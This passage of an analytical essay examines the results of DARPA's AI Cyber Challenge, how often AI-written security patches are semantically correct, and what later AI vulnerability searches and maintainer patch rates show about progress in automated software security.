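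*SoK* concludes that stability explains most of the gap in scores, but that seems too strong for Trail of Bits. By the paper's list, 47 of the 63 seeded flaws were in challenges from the first two phases. If Trail of Bits had earned all its 219.4 points on those 47, it would have averaged 4.7 points per flaw. At that rate, the remaining 16 flaws would have added about 75 points, less than half of the 173 points by which it trailed Team Atlanta. Failures could easily have decided second place, however, where the margin was much smaller.

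A low score therefore doesn't show that a team's methods were weak. The crashes still matter to anyone who wants to run one of these systems, because a system stops finding flaws once its disk is full.

The pooled rates are less affected, because when one system stops, another may still find the flaw. But they probably understate what the methods could do. Plain fuzzing found 34 flaws. The finalists together found 32 of these but proved neither of the other two, even though every finalist used fuzzing. Adding those two would raise the discovery rate only from 86% to 89%. *SoK* attributes such misses mainly to practical obstacles. For example, one flaw caused a crash only on the second run of the same input, so a system that tested each proof only once discarded valid ones.

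### Whether the patches were correct

A patch can stop a crash and pass every test but still be wrong. A semantically correct patch removes the cause of the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour, and automatic tests can only partly check this.

*SoK* measured the difference by giving the proofs for the 63 seeded flaws to two fairly simple patching agents, both using a 2025 language model. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was one of the eight agents in Team Atlanta's system. Human reviewers then read every patch that passed the automatic tests.

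| Agent | Patches that passed the tests | Correct on review | Wrong, as a share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta's agent | 57 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 38% |

Judged by automatic tests alone, these agents would have had patch rates of 90% and 84%. After review, the rates were 49% and 52%. Any automatic patching rate based only on stopping the crash and passing the test suite could be inflated by a similar amount, at least for flaws like these.

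#### What the wrong patches did

One of the systemd flaws shows how a patch can suppress a crash without fixing its cause. A program releases memory when it has finished using it. Releasing the same memory twice, called a double free, can crash the program or let an attacker corrupt its data. In systemd, a shared function releases the memory and should then clear the variable that pointed to it, so that later clean-up code does not release the memory again. In the version with the planted flaw, the function did not clear the variable.

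Some of the agents' patches cleared the variable only where the proof had caused a crash. The proof then no longer caused a crash, but every other part of systemd that called the shared function still had the flaw, so the correct repair is inside that function. Another patch deleted one of the instructions to release memory, which stopped the double free, but the program then never released the memory.

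For endless loops, the agents often capped the number of iterations instead of correcting the condition that kept the loop going. Such a cap can also cut off a legitimate large file. One of these loops was a famous PDFBox bug that a researcher had presented at a hacker camp in 2011. The project had long since fixed it, but the organisers put it back. The models may well have seen the original fix in their training data, but neither the finalists nor the two agents produced a valid patch.

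Other patches changed what the program did. In libavif, an image library, one patch stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours, a case that no test covered.

Reviewers can disagree about how strict to be, and their strictness affects how many patches pass. The organisers' notes on systemd, for example, describe one flaw with several "good" repairs but only one that a maintainer would accept.

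#### How the finalists compare

The organisers reviewed the finalists' patches by hand after testing them, so the 68% patch rate (43 flaws) should not be reduced by the same 38–46%. The finalists also repaired 16 flaws for which neither simple agent produced a correct patch, including the double free in systemd. But these repairs are the combined work of seven systems, some with several agents.

The two agents together correctly patched 36 flaws, including nine that no finalist had patched. They had the advantage of being given proofs that competing systems had to find first. Time pressure also mattered. Team Atlanta's agent could repair one of the Wireshark flaws in the experiment, but during the contest its system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that. The finalists patched 43 flaws, so with these nine, the methods of 2025 could patch at least 52 of the 63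 flaws, or 83%, given the proofs and enough time.

*SoK* also reports the share of each finalist's patches that were accurate: 83.8% for Team Atlanta, 79.2% for Trail of Bits, 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for Fuzzing Brain. Given the scoring rules, the last two figures don't show that most of those teams' patches were semantically wrong.

The official scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025) counts a patch as inaccurate if it cannot be applied, does not build or fails to stop any known flaw. Extra patches also count as inaccurate, even if they work, so a system that submits three perfect patches for one flaw has an accuracy of 33%. Patches that build but fail the program's functional tests count neither for nor against a system.

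*SoK* labels its figures as excluding duplicates, which seems to contradict this. The label probably refers only to duplicate proofs, since the paper's account of the scoring agrees with the guide. The paper attributes the low figures for Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, which probably occurred because their systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Unlike Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' systems, neither calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover its proofs.

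These accuracy figures therefore can't be compared with the 46% and 38% for the simple agents, because they aren't rates of semantic error. They do give a rough upper limit on semantic error for the best teams. Six of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches were inaccurate for any reason, so at most 16% were semantically wrong, if the organisers counted every patch they rejected on review as inaccurate. *SoK* suggests that finalists with higher accuracy benefited from testing patches against several proofs, fuzzing the patched program or having a model criticise its own work. But the finalists also chose which patches to submit, while the simple agents attempted all 63 flaws. Shellphish, with its five minutes of extra fuzzing, was the only team with no inaccurate patches, but it submitted only 11.

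## Using the results to judge how fast AI cyber ability is growing

The percentages from DARPA's contests are an unreliable guide to how fast AI cyber ability is growing. The machines proved flaws in 24% of the programs in the 2016 final, then found 37% of the seeded flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the 2025 final. Yet the systems together patched all 590 known flaws in the 2015 qualifier and only 68% of 63 in 2025, although machines almost certainly did not get worse at patching in those ten years.

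### Why 2016 and 2025 give no growth rate

Almost everything about the task changed between the two finals.

| | 2016 final | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 small services written for the contest | 24 open-source projects of up to 4.9 million lines |
| What the systems received | Compiled binaries | Source code and harnesses |
| Proof required | Taking control of the program or reading protected memory | Making the program fail |
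| What earned points | Keeping programs running, resisting rivals, exploiting rivals | Proofs, patches, judgements on warnings, bundles |
| Main tools | Fuzzing and symbolic execution | Fuzzing and language models |
| Total behind the percentage | 82 programs | 63 seeded flaws |
| Pooled result | 20 programs (24%) | 54 flaws (86%) |

The 2025 task was harder because the software was far larger and messier, but easier because the systems could read the source code and no longer had to write a working exploit. Dropping the exploit requirement alone makes a big difference. In 2016, Mechanical Phish identified exploitable crashes in more than 40 of the 82 programs. Under the 2025 standard, it would have succeeded on about half the programs, twice the share that all seven systems together managed under the 2016 rules.

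Measuring a growth rate would require the same test at both dates, and nobody has run one. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2016 systems worked purely on binaries. They would have needed a rebuild to enter the 2025 contest. The two finals show that machines moved from working on small purpose-built programs to working on software that people use, but not how fast the underlying ability grew.

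### The rise from 37% to 86%

The 2024 and 2025 rounds are easier to compare, because both used seeded flaws in open-source software. The language models also improved in between. But so many other things changed that the models' share of the rise is unclear:

- The semifinal used five projects and the final 24, with different flaws.
- The systems had larger budgets and more time in the final, and the teams had another year to build them.
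- The pooled result covered 42 teams in 2024 and seven in 2025. This should have lowered the 2025 rate, since fewer systems have fewer chances to find each flaw, although the seven were the strongest.
- In the final, a patch could count even if the team had not proved the flaw itself. This affects the patch rate but not the discovery rate.

Plain fuzzing, without any language model, found 54% of the flaws seeded in the final, while all the semifinal systems together had found only 37% of those seeded in the semifinal. Fuzzing did not improve that much in a year, so the final's flaws were easier to fuzz, the extra computing time helped, many of the 2024 systems worked badly, or some combination of these. This means that 17 of the 49 percentage points gained between the semifinal and the final could have come without better language models. The other 32 points came from a mixture of better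 models, better engineering and different flaws.

DARPA called the final a "pivotal inflection point" in the title of its announcement. Carney, the programme manager, stressed the patches more than the discoveries. In The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), he cites signs that a system may be able to patch a flaw it found itself where other methods of generating code struggle. Xu and colleagues, some of whom built the fourth-placed system, see a "fundamental shift" away from purely manual repair, though they still quote the uncorrected figures of 77% and 61%. The results support these claims that something has become possible.

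*SoK*, by contrast, argues that the main bottleneck in the final was combining techniques into a system that runs reliably, not the techniques themselves. Team Atlanta, which won, partly agreed, writing afterwards that the contest had demanded extreme engineering reliability as well as new methods. If this is right, some of the rise between the rounds came from teams learning to keep large systems running. That progress is useful, but it is a poor basis for predicting what AI models will be able to do.

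### Later models on the same flaws

Testing newer models on the same flaws gives a cleaner measurement. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports such a test for patching. Team members at Georgia Tech gave coding agents the final's 63 seeded flaws, each with the source code, an input that triggered the crash and the crash log. They tried ten combinations of agent software and language model, all current in February 2026, with default settings and up to three attempts per flaw. They reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

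Their baseline was the experiment in *SoK* that used Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

| Agents | Correct patches | Share of the 63 flaws | Correct, as a share of patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 baseline | 33 | 52% | 62% |
| Weakest combination, 2026 | about 36 | 57% | about 60% |
| Best combinations, 2026 | about 45 | 71% | about 80% |

The best combinations correctly patched about 12 more flaws than a model a year older. Nearly all of this gain came because a larger share of the patches that passed the automatic tests were correct. In the baseline, 53 patches passed. In 2026, about 56 did, if the 45 correct patches were 80% of those that passed. A benchmark that relied on automatic tests would therefore have shown hardly any progress.

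The size of the gain is uncertain because each combination ran only once, and the best of ten single runs will be partly lucky. The weakest 2026 combination beat the baseline by only three flaws. A year of development probably added between 5 and 19 percentage points, depending more on the choice of model than on the choice of agent software. The test also predates Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic used to begin a large search for flaws in April 2026, so it leaves out most of that year's progress.

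Newer models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Team Atlanta says the detailed contest data had not yet been published, which limits direct copying. But the organisers modelled most of the seeded flaws on past ones whose fixes have long been public. Daniel Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026), an account of a September 2026 benchmark of that name, reports that about one in four of the agents' fixes were memorised. At that rate, about 11 of the 45 patches would be memorised, almost as many as the entire gain over the baseline. Older models can memorise fixes too, though, so only the difference in memorisation between the two generations would distort the comparison.

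Knowing about a flaw does not guarantee a good patch either. One of the 63 flaws was a variant of a well-known one in Log4j, a Java logging library. The Log4j flaw let attackers use a lookup feature to make a server fetch and run their code. The correct repair is to switch that feature off, but many of the 2026 agents left it on and restricted it to certain protocols.

Xu and colleagues compared designs instead of model generations. They used 19 Java flaws from the contest's delta scans and again supplied the proofs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 16, while their best purpose-built patching system repaired 13. A patch counted if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so some of the 16 are probably wrong. Still, Claude Code did at least as well as designs that the finalists had spent two years developing, although it used far more model output. *Prism* (2026) describes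 another purpose-built system, which fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, or 84%. This set is larger than the final's 63, so the 84% rate does not extend the series in the table.

These tests cover only patching. For discovery, the nearest equivalent is CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models' success rate on these flaws rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Because the flaws stay the same, this is better evidence of rapid growth than DARPA's two rounds. But the flaws are all public, and CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw from a description, which is easier than finding one without a hint.

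### The systems after the contest

All seven finalists published their code, and US agencies offered a further $1.4 million to teams that showed they had used their technology in critical infrastructure. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code more than half a year later and judged the systems still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Team Atlanta's system needed over 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage in a cloud environment that no longer existed. Four teams had released a standalone version or a guide to running their system locally.

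Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built a common platform that runs on an ordinary machine and moved the winning system onto it. The system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects. All eight projects were already in OSS-Fuzz, so ordinary fuzzing had presumably missed these bugs.

Newer models have found far more flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search of the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. In one run, the system confirmed 948 such flaws and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents built a working exploit for each flaw, at roughly $1,280 per flaw. People were publicly discussing about a third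 of the flaws, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

In the 2025 final, most single systems spent between $900 and $2,700 per flaw found. OpenAI's cost per flaw was similar, but its agents achieved much more. They took full control of one of the world's most closely examined pieces of software, while the contest required only an input that made a program fail. The comparison is rough because the contest figures include computing costs and OpenAI's figure covers only the model, but it is still strong evidence of progress in little more than a year.

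However, the 948 flaws can't be converted into a discovery rate, because nobody knows how many flaws of this kind the kernel contains. The count also depends partly on spending, since a search with a bigger budget would probably have found more.

The overlap between separate searches gives a rough estimate of the unknown total number of flaws. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and a second finds 80, including 40 of the first 100. The second search found 40% of the first set. If it also found 40% of all flaws, the total is 80 / 0.4, or 200. But similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often, but gives no figures from which to estimate a total.

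### Patches written, accepted and installed

OpenAI now regards patching, rather than finding flaws, as the bottleneck. A patch helps users only after someone writes it, the software's maintainers accept and release it, and users install it. DARPA's contest tested whether AI systems could write patches, which the organisers reviewed in place of maintainers. OpenAI's figure of 948 is also a count of patches written.

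Anthropic's search of open-source software, part of a programme called Project Glasswing, gives the best public figures on the second. Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard, which showed the following on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
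| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched in a released version | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside review and may include false alarms. Human review limits how many confirmed flaws reach maintainers, so slow patching explains only part of the gap between 37,966 and 629.

The press reported a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck (2026), in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and Poireault (2026) repeated that count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, which would put the fixed share at about 4%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are only the flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include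 every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The larger number is the better measure of patching and puts the fixed share at 12%. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its own product.

Even 12% is hard to interpret, because many of the reports were only weeks old. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) records an earlier reading of the dashboard: by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. By November, more than five months later, maintainers had released 629 patches in total, so they had patched at most 39% of those 1,596 flaws. Some of the rest need no patch, because they were duplicates or Anthropic withdrew them. By comparison, the systems in the 2025 final took only hours to patch 80% of the seeded flaws they found.

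There is some evidence that maintainers are speeding up. Linux kernel releases used to fix roughly 500 catalogued vulnerabilities each and now fix nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026), which cites a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. OpenAI also says that kernel maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws it found. A large project can therefore fix about four times as many flaws when it has to, but it's unclear whether the kernel maintainers are keeping up, since the number of reports has risen too.

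Smaller projects have struggled more. Curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, according to VulnCheck. The other nine were awaiting assessment. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only if they are filed publicly, citing an "avalanche" of reports.

Skilled people can relieve some of this pressure. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how dozens of the company's engineers worked with maintainers and an OpenAI model to check findings and propose repairs. In the first week they submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports across 19 projects. This is faster than maintainers could work alone, but it depended heavily on human help, which the contest did not allow.

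Anthropic expects fixes to come faster. It will publish serious flaws reported from January 2027 after 30 days and others after 45, down from 90 days for both. Anthropic argues that models can now help write the fixes and that a flaw is less likely to stay secret for months. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, where installing the fix is often the slowest step. None of the 2026 counts covers installation, and Anthropic cautions that users may not have widely installed the patches it lists as released.
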